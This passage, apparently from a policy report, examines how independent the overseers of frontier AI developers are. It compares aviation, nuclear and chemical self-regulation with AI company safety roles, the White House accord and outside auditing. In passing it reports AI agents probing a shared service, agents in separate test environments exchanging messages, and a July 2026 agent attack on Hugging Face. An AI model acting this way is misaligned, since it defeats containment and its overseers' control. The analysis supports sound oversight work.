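The FAA's own managers were also susceptible to pressure. According to the House committee, they sometimes sided with Boeing against the FAA's technical experts, for example on the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of staff in the FAA's aircraft certification service thought there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety. Boeing did not hire or pay these managers and staff, so an overseer can pass most of the checks in the table and still give way to a powerful industry. It therefore helps if someone else, such as a legislature, can see when managers overrule their experts.

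The report is limited as evidence because one political party's staff wrote it and examined delegation only at Boeing. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The staff replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the rules needed to be fixed.

### What independence costs

The FAA delegated because it has limited staff and because the engineers who design a flight-control system know it better than any outsider. Aviation regulators in other countries delegate too. The FAA planned to delegate low-risk, well-understood work and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. A regulator can divide the work this way only if it learns early enough which features are new and how they could fail. In frontier AI, where much of the work is new, the same rule would leave little to delegate.

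An outsider at an AI company has a similar disadvantage. A researcher who has watched a training run for two months may notice that the agents have started probing a shared service. An assessor on a three-week visit would probably see only a long list of unfamiliar log entries. But the researcher depends on the company for her salary, promotion and shares, and her manager may want the run to finish on time.

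At Boeing, some insiders saw problems but had no duty to tell the regulator. The obvious fix is to have insiders report directly to an outside body. An AI company's monitoring staff could do this for certain events, with legal protection from retaliation. The outside body would then need enough expertise to understand warnings and follow them up, which is easier than finding every problem itself.

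The shortage of experts makes independence harder to achieve. Many people who can judge whether a test environment will contain a capable model learned the skill at a company that trains such models. If a regulator barred everyone who had worked for a developer, owned shares in one or hoped to join one, it might have almost nobody left. It can instead assign people to assess developers they have no ties to. Even then, a person with shares in one developer should not assess its closest rival, because they might gain from being too harsh.

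### Remedies and what they give up

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier AI developers pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and select and pay the assessors. This would remove two of the seven problems, but a developer could no longer choose the team that knows its systems best. Developers might also stop contributing if they disliked the results, so the fund would be much more secure if the law made payment compulsory. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money, which would give the companies some influence over how the fund begins.

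A third party can assign assessors at random, as in Gujarat, but this works best when the assessors are interchangeable. Any certified firm in Gujarat could measure soot, whereas a random draw among AI assessors could send a team of biologists to test a model's hacking skills. A regulator could draw at random from a list of teams qualified for the test, but if only three teams qualify and one has a conflict of interest, the draw is between two.

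Rotation limits how cosy an assessor and a company can become. It also loses knowledge, because a new team has to learn how the company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where this learning is expensive, as it would be in AI. The old system in Gujarat had a three-year limit and still produced false reports, since the plant could replace one lenient auditor with another. So rotation needs to be combined with assignment by someone other than the company. The outgoing team could work alongside its successor for one assessment to pass on what it has learned.

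A cooling-off period stops an assessor from moving straight to a company they have just examined. It will also make fewer people want to be assessors. Developers are the main employers in this field, and an engineer may reasonably refuse a two-year assessment job if it means another year out of work afterward. Whoever imposes the wait may have to pay her during it. A narrower rule could bar her only from the companies she assessed.

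Protected reporting gives an overseer recourse when a company interferes. Koivula and Tlaie want a secure channel for assessors and penalties for companies that retaliate. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls for a wider standard that would also protect independent researchers who find flaws in AI systems without being invited to look. Under these protections, companies lose some control over confidential information, and someone has to investigate reports that turn out to be mistaken or malicious. The protections still seem worthwhile, as long as reports go to a body that can keep information confidential.

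### How independent are AI assessors?

An AI assessor can refuse every fee from a developer and still depend on it. Suppose a nonprofit assessor has a budget of $1 million a year, and the developer gives it free use of models and computing power that would otherwise cost $400,000. The nonprofit can truthfully say it takes no money from the developer, but without the gift it would have to spend 40% of its budget to run the same tests. It should publish the gift's value at the normal price and name who can withdraw it.

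A common fund could pay for computing power, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model. A laboratory can get a relief valve from the manufacturer even if the plant refuses to cooperate, whereas only the developer can supply an unreleased model. In its call for research proposals, *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected*, Coefficient Giving describes significant limits on outside evaluators' access and expects tighter security to worsen those limits. For AI, a legal right of access would therefore probably do more for independence than changing who pays.

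Equity is a less visible tie. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors who used to work for AI companies may still own shares they cannot yet sell. If a former employee has shares worth $2 million and a critical finding lowers the company's value by 1%, she loses $20,000. She can disclose the shares and stay out of assessments of that company. A promise to sell them would not be enough if she has to wait two years for permission.

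Then there is the hope of another invitation. Imagine that a developer pays an assessor $300,000 per assessment and is likely to hold four more. The assessor expects a 90% chance of being invited to each one, but only 50% after a harsh report. The harsh report then has an expected cost of:

4 assessments × $300,000 × (0.9 − 0.5) = $480,000

That is more than the fee for the current job, and the developer has not had to threaten anyone. An assessor that takes no fees faces the same problem if its reputation and future funding depend on being one of the few groups with access.

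Credit ratings provide some evidence of this kind of pressure. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Donations can free an assessor from relying on fees, but donors may have interests of their own. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent safety audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). According to The Decoder, AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies who Brundage says want more accountability. These donors may well want tough audits of their employers, but they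 may also own shares in them, so an institute funded this way should publish who its large donors are and whether they have any say in its work.

Hardly any AI assessor could answer all seven questions well, but it would be a mistake to ignore all the others. Readers can instead adjust for the direction in which an assessor is under pressure. If an assessor that depends on a developer's goodwill reports a serious problem, that finding deserves more weight than the same assessor's praise, because the assessor had a reason to omit the problem.

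## How do voluntary company safety roles differ from roles a regulator enforces?

The people who check safety inside an AI company face some of the same pressures as its outside assessors. The company pays them and can usually dismiss them. In most cases it also wrote the rules that created their posts, so it can rewrite those rules when they become inconvenient.

### The posts at three developers

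Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It makes one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), responsible for carrying out the policy. The RSO approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, receives reports that staff have broken the policy, and interprets it in unclear cases. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. The RSO and the chief executive approve the report and decide whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead.

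The policy does not specify who appoints or dismisses the RSO, or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. As a co-founder, Kaplan is hard to ignore, but he also has a stake in the company whose models he approves.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company, choose their own successors, and can appoint a majority of the company's directors. Under the policy, the trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. The trust has the most influence when Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because competitors' models would pose similar risks anyway, since both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report.

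The board must consult the trust before changing the policy but does not need its approval, so it could remove the trust's right to approve those reports over the trust's objections. The trustees could respond by replacing the directors they appoint, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee has more formal power, since it can require safeguards or stop a model's release. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's own board.

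Google DeepMind gives less detail. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 requires a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold for a dangerous capability. "Appropriate" governance bodies then review and approve the plan. The framework lists DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google-wide compliance council as examples. Google can therefore choose which council reviews a given plan.

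| Role | Who appoints | What it decides | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic) | The policy does not specify | Approves Risk Reports and related plans with the chief executive | The policy has no procedure for a disagreement |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | The existing trustees | Appoints directors, approves outside reviewers and some Risk Reports | A large supermajority of shareholders can change the trust |
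| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) | OpenAI's leadership | Recommends whether safeguards are sufficient | The chief executive or a designated person |
| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | The nonprofit's board | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Company managers cannot, under the 2025 agreements |
| Review councils (Google DeepMind) | Google, with no published procedure | Approve response plans for dangerous capabilities | The framework does not specify |

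### A safety officer and an airline executive

US aviation rules give an airline's accountable executive, usually the chief executive, final authority over its operations and control of the money and staff they need. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is in some ways closer to an airline's safety manager, but the comparison with an accountable executive is still useful because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes the RSO responsible for implementing it.

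| | Airline's accountable executive | Anthropic's RSO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Federal regulation | Company policy |
| Protection from dismissal | None, but the airline must name a replacement | None in the policy, and Anthropic could abolish the post |
| Duty to report outside | The airline must report accidents and certain mechanical failures to federal agencies | No personal duty, though Anthropic promises to publish Risk Reports |
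| Power to stop | Final authority over operations; the regulator can also ground the airline | Approves relevant decisions, some of them with the chief executive |
| Penalty for failure | The regulator can fine the airline or revoke its certificate | None in the policy |
| Who can change the rules | The regulator, usually after public consultation | Anthropic's board |

An airline can replace an accountable executive who grounds too many aircraft, much as an AI company can replace a cautious safety officer. But the airline can't leave the post empty, the replacement has the same legal duties, and the regulator can ask why the previous executive left.

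Federal law prohibits airlines from punishing employees who report safety violations. Anthropic's policy promises its staff similar protection. Staff can choose who receives a report of noncompliance, and a complaint about the RSO must also be able to reach a board member. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a serious safety risk, it must notify the board but only "may" tell the public.

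A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard these cases can be to judge from outside. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation and said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled it. A member of Congress said it looked as if the company was firing whistleblowers. OpenAI did not identify the information or the organisation, so either account could be right. If a law names an official recipient for safety concerns, an employee can report there without guessing whether the company will treat the report as a leak.

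An airline's accountable executive can also cite a regulator's rules in internal disputes. If the finance director objects to grounding ten aircraft for repairs, the executive can reply that flying them would break the law and put the airline's certificate at risk. An RSO who wants to delay a model can cite only company policy, which the finance director can suggest changing.

None of this guarantees that the regulator will act promptly. The FAA did not charge Boeing any of the extra penalty for missing obligations under their 2015 settlement until February 2021, when it asked for $5.4 million.

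### When a promise becomes enforceable

California law can penalise a large AI developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework. This gives company promises some legal force, but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its responses to California's requirements in separate compliance documents, so a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of the law.

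OpenAI also has separate voluntary and compliance documents. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners from two advocacy groups, the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with California and EU rules is weaker than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stopping further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability, and makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The Frontier Governance Framework omits both provisions. It also allows for outside input, whereas the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties on tests.

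The paper cites this as a reason to doubt OpenAI's commitment to the missing promises. That may be too strong, since a careful lawyer would advise almost any company to keep experimental commitments out of a document that can lead to fines. But the omission means the promises most relevant to catastrophe may have the least legal force.

OpenAI had promised to review the voluntary document at least once a year, and to update it before any model reached a critical level. By September 2026 the April 2025 version was still in place, although OpenAI had already designated its new model, Astra, as critical for cybersecurity. In August OpenAI had said it would update the document and adopt new safeguards. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was writing its rules for critical models after it already had one. An airline, by contrast, would risk losing its certificate if it flew a new type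 of aircraft before agreeing the maintenance rules for it.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Before 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The commitment allowed some flexibility. Under an earlier version of the policy, if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. The standard did not depend on what other developers did.

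The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 abandoned this. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

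An example with invented numbers shows what this argument depends on. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year and its less careful rival has a 3% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.97) = 3.97%

If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 3%. So a pause makes this year more dangerous only if it raises the rival's risk above 3.97%. That could happen if the rival depends on the careful developer's safety research or if customers reward it for moving faster. The effect may also come later, when the rival has the most capable model and nobody more careful is close behind. Anthropic could be right, but nobody has measured these effects, and the company concedes that the situation it fears had not yet arisen.

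Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety argument. It would then delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

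Both promises leave Anthropic to judge whether it is ahead and how good its competitors' safeguards are, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure. Neither promise would apply in a close race between developers with mixed safety records, which is probably when pausing voluntarily is hardest.

No outside authority had to agree to the change. Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons, which is more than many companies do when they weaken a commitment, but critics could only complain. An airline that wanted to inspect its engines less often because its competitors did could not exempt itself from the required inspections. The regulator would enforce the same requirement against those competitors, so the airline would not have to choose between safe engines and staying in business.

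Anthropic itself suggests something similar for AI: the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. The February change is decent evidence for a regulator even if one accepts Anthropic's reasons for it, because a company that sincerely wants to pause may still decide that it cannot do so alone.

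### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit must use its assets for its charitable purpose. State attorneys general enforce this duty. To turn its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object.

They used this leverage to obtain commitments. The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), described an investigation lasting a year and a half, followed by concessions meant to protect the charitable assets and ensure that safety would have priority. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions across the two states. The most relevant to safety are these:

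- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release.
- The committee's chair must sit only on the nonprofit's board, and at least one other director must do the same within a year.
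- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.
- OpenAI's leaders must meet the attorneys general's staff regularly, and the company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year.

OpenAI's safety commitments fall between a company policy and a law. Anthropic could remove its Responsible Scaling Officer with a board vote, but OpenAI cannot remove its safety committee's powers that way because it made the commitments to someone outside the company. California's attorney general may also hire experts at the OpenAI nonprofit's expense. However, an attorney general's office has lawyers rather than AI inspectors. Most of the safety terms cover who makes a decision and what they may consider, and none specifies how secure a test environment must be.

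There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter, its chair, testified in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Although he was describing his own committee, and there is no public detail on which models it delayed or why, his testimony is better evidence than a description of the committee's role.

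The authors of Not For Private Gain went through the 20 commitments in September 2026 and gave each a status. They found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with another eight, mostly because they knew of no breach. One was partly met, one was uncertain and two were not yet due. They called the remaining three "potentially noncompliant":

- **Deciding safety matters only by the mission.** The authors argue that the Hugging Face attack and other incidents cast doubt on this.
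- **Resources for the nonprofit.** They found no public evidence that it had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the members of its safety committee are part-time.
- **A majority of independent directors.** Only one director, Sam Altman, works for OpenAI, but the authors say that a majority have business ties to the company or interests in the sector.

The people who assessed OpenAI's commitments had opposed the restructuring, so they had no reason to be generous. Even so, their inability to check eight of the commitments may be more worrying than the three doubtful ones. The contract that gives the committee its approval right and the agreement on resources are not public. OpenAI could be doing everything it promised, and only the company and perhaps the attorneys general would know.

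The commitment to consider only the mission would be hard to enforce even with full access. If the directors approved a training run that later went wrong, they could say they believed that having the best model would help humanity, and a court would need evidence that they were really thinking about revenue. A duty to test the environment's isolation before the run would be much easier to check, because it only requires finding out whether the test took place.

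The rule requiring a second nonprofit-only director shows that a precise commitment can lead a company to act on time but may change little. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, says the appointment met the requirement but not its intent, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Those nine must put the mission first when they act for the nonprofit, but they are also responsible for a business with investors.

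California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state describes the Hugging Face attack as "entirely foreseeable". No court has yet tested these allegations. The reported claims are public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which a state can bring against companies that never signed an agreement with it. A lawsuit like this can punish a failure and perhaps compel changes, but it came four months after the attack, whereas a safety committee could have acted before the test began.

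States would also find it difficult to use the same approach on other developers. The attorneys general could bargain because OpenAI held charitable assets and wanted permission to restructure. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no comparable nonprofit to convert, so a state that wants similar terms from them would probably need legislation.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

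Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of controls and audits that each company agreed to put in place:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
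3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

This structure is close to the three lines of defence that banks use, with an outside auditor added. It is sensible, and its first layer covers training as well as release, unlike many early safety commitments. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

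The accord contains no enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. The president's signature does not make it law. It gives no agency the right to inspect a company, sets no fine for breaking it, and does not define what a control must achieve. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalised self-regulation and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations over time.

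The signatories set the first dates on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" for the board committee to meet by the same date. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards. The auditor would then have to wait or help write the standards it will later audit against. In both cases, the company chooses the auditor and could set standards that are easy to meet.

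The accord may still have some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has linked its agreements with outside evaluators to the accord, although they also followed months of pressure over the Hugging Face attack. A public promise can also create legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it is already investigating several AI developers over potentially unfair or deceptive practices. If a signatory advertised that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC might have a case. Its case would be much weaker if the signatory had hired an auditor but given it too little to examine.

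The accord also came shortly before a federal review that could lead to a different approach. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. The report would therefore be due around the start of February, just after the companies' own deadlines.

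### The nuclear operators' institute

The best-known success of industry self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other reactors realised that one operator's mistake could shut down the whole industry, and they founded INPO before the end of the year. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

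The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of experienced people, many of them from other companies' plants, to examine each station about every two years. They watch operators work, compare what they see with the industry's best practice and grade the plant. INPO keeps the reports confidential so that staff can admit problems without making them public. It also shares the grades with the chief executives of other operators, so a chief executive whose plant has the lowest grade has to meet peers who know the grade and whose own reactors' future depends on that plant's safety.

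Criticism from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, was not always enough to make plant owners act. During the 1980s, INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism directly to the company's board, and the two most senior executives left. INPO had identified the plant as a problem, but the owner acted only after a regulator used its power to close the plant.

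Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's insurer, is owned by the operators and requires its American reactor members to belong to INPO. It considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a poor review costs an operator money even if the NRC takes no action.

American reactors became much more reliable in the years after INPO began, with far fewer unplanned shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC was also tightening its requirements after Three Mile Island. Every operator of a commercial reactor joined INPO, so there is no group of non-members for comparison. The record is good evidence that peer review can work alongside a strong regulator, but it provides almost no evidence about how peer review would work without one.

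### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried something similar with much weaker sanctions. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, launched Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes on subjects such as pollution, accident prevention and transport. For most of roughly the first 15 years, they largely assessed themselves. Outside certification was not compulsory, and members faced little risk of expulsion.

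Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used a federal database of toxic chemical releases reported by plants, weighted each release by its toxicity, and compared plants with others of similar size in the same line of business. Their data ran from 1987 to 1996, covering years before and after the programme began.

Companies with relatively dirty plants were more likely to join the programme. Members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. A member could benefit from the programme's reputation while other members did the work.

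The study relied on plants' own reports of their releases, and because companies chose whether to join, members may have differed from other companies in ways the researchers could not measure. But later work with a different method found an effect in the same direction. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied about 3,300 plants between 1988 and 2001, and used membership among other companies in the same industry to help separate the programme's effect from differences between companies that join and those that don't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

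In a companion paper, the same two researchers found nearly the opposite for accidents. They estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69%, or roughly three accidents a year for every 100 plants. If both results are right, companies may have put their effort where failure would be most visible. An explosion makes the news and hurts every member's reputation, while few people notice when a plant releases slightly more solvent than last year. But both estimates use the same method to correct for which companies join, so a flaw in it could affect both.

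The accident result is more relevant to AI disasters than the pollution results, and it supports voluntary schemes. But it mostly covers accidents that happen often enough to be counted, and AI catastrophes would be too rare for that.

### How well do these lessons fit AI?

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons for AI from industry-led safety schemes, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. It uses regulatory documents, incident statistics, expert assessments and case histories, and makes five recommendations to industry bodies and two to national regulators. It argues that voluntary schemes can be important because AI companies have expertise and resources that can help address new risks.

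This conclusion is reasonable, but Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which they considered industry groups key to improving safety. Both industries also had powerful regulators throughout. A study that started with the chemical industry might have produced a less encouraging list. The comparison therefore supports adding a voluntary scheme to regulation more than replacing regulation with one.

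As with the nuclear operators, there are only a few AI developers, and a disaster at one would probably bring restrictions on all of them. Each therefore has a reason to care about the others' safety, as the operators did after 1979.

Candour is harder for AI developers than it was for nuclear plant operators, because AI developers compete directly for the same customers and researchers. In the early years of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), most American electricity companies had a regional monopoly, so an engineer from Ohio could inspect a plant in Georgia without learning anything that would win customers. An Anthropic engineer who examined OpenAI's training run would see the methods that OpenAI most wants to protect. An AI version of INPO could use its own permanent inspectors, or limit visits to security and incident response, where a company has less to lose by explaining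 its practices.

The accord currently resembles Responsible Care more than INPO. It has an outside auditor, which most Responsible Care members lacked for years. But no regulator is prepared to act on the auditor's findings, no insurer raises a company's premium after a bad report, and the accord has no procedure for expelling a member.

### What voluntary roles do well

Companies can create a safety role much faster than a government can. Congress told the FAA in 2010 to require safety management systems at airlines, and the FAA issued its final rule in 2015. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. If a regulator took five years to write its first rule for AI agents, the systems it wrote the rule for would no longer be in use.

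Some of those revisions reflect lessons learned. Anthropic first planned a full set of tests every three months, but changed the interval to six months after finding that the schedule pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It also dropped a fixed safety margin for how much more computing power a model could use before its next test, because the science did not support a precise number. It has twice revised its definition of a model that can automate AI research, and admits that this threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". If a law had fixed the first version of each rule, companies might still be following it.

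People in voluntary company safety roles also tend to know the technology well, and a new regulator may struggle to match their knowledge. An experienced researcher inside the company can ask for a different test and have the result within days. Staff may also write more honestly for a colleague than for a regulator. For example, Anthropic promises to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, but a lawyer might well advise against that admission if the report could lead to a fine.

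Reporting problems candidly and quickly helps only if somebody acts on the reports. In May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages. The company did not recognise the significance of this at the time, and nobody with the authority to stop the runs stopped them.

The freedom to revise a policy also allows a company to weaken it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its trust the power to approve outside reviewers. But in July it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive unredacted Risk Reports, and instead guaranteed them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic explains that some of the material is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company, which may be true. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a change reflects a lesson learned, a security concern or commercial pressure.

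A regulator could keep much of the flexibility by letting a developer tighten its policy immediately and notify the regulator afterwards, but requiring approval before the developer weakens a safeguard or removes someone's power to stop a run. Britain's nuclear regulator already has a stricter power. Once it has approved an operator's safety arrangements, the operator cannot change them in either direction without its consent. Under the looser rule, Anthropic could have moved to six-monthly tests after explaining why they were better, but it would have had to convince the regulator before giving up its pledge to pause.

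## How much have AI companies let outside assessors see and publish?

Before 2026, an outside assessor usually tested one model shortly before its release, under a private contract with the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how this worked at the company and includes extracts from the contracts.

Outside teams tested how long GPT-5 could work on its own, how well it could plan laboratory work and hack, and whether it would deceive people or undermine their oversight. Some received versions without the usual safeguards, and some could read the model's written reasoning, which can sometimes reveal that a model is doing badly on purpose. In other cases, outsiders reviewed OpenAI's methods instead of running tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to estimate how dangerous a malicious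 user could make it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise it. OpenAI changed the retraining in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting others.

The contracts gave OpenAI a lot of control over what assessors could publish. Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval for any publication, and OpenAI's confidential information included the contract terms and anything assessors discovered by using an unreleased model. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several outside reports did appear, including METR's on GPT-5. But under these extracts, an assessor without approval could not publish and apparently could not disclose the approval requirement.

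Assessors who test a model near release also learn little about what happened earlier. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI developers, that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. That let them look a little further back, but they couldn't tell from a checkpoint which rewards had shaped it, what staff used it for, or whether anyone monitored that use. A model that the company never plans to release may get no outside test. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on such a model.

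METR had already started to change its approach. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced regular assessments of the risk of losing control of AI across each company, instead of one model at a time. METR also reviewed companies' own risk reports, sometimes harshly. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR thought had little value as evidence of overall risk because of its sample size and wording, among other problems.

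### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for comparing arrangements like these. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in a finding, given what they saw and how much they had to rely on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Speak mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
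| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | The recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out deception by the company that would materially affect the findings | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims to monitor every agent its staff run. An auditor at the lowest level might test the model and accept the claim. At AAL-2 she would expect to read monitoring records and question the people who respond to alerts. At AAL-4 she could establish that the company had not hidden a second group of agents from her, though nobody yet knows how to do this.

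The paper also recommends that auditors choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's. It says auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds, because a change to the model or the software around it can make the finding misleading within days or weeks. The paper accepts that the public may get a redacted report while the company's board, executives and in some cases a regulator get the full one.

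Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper, and all three organisations would gain work and access if developers took its advice. The levels are still a useful yardstick, but they measure the auditor's confidence, not the reader's. A company could show an auditor almost everything and then redact nearly all of the published report, and the level would be high even though the public could check very little.

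### The pledges of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. His first proposed step was for every frontier developer to promise "ongoing, employee-like access" to outside evaluators embedded in the company, as worded in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend. They would examine training processes as well as finished models.

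Without waiting for anyone else, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon called this a good idea and said that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

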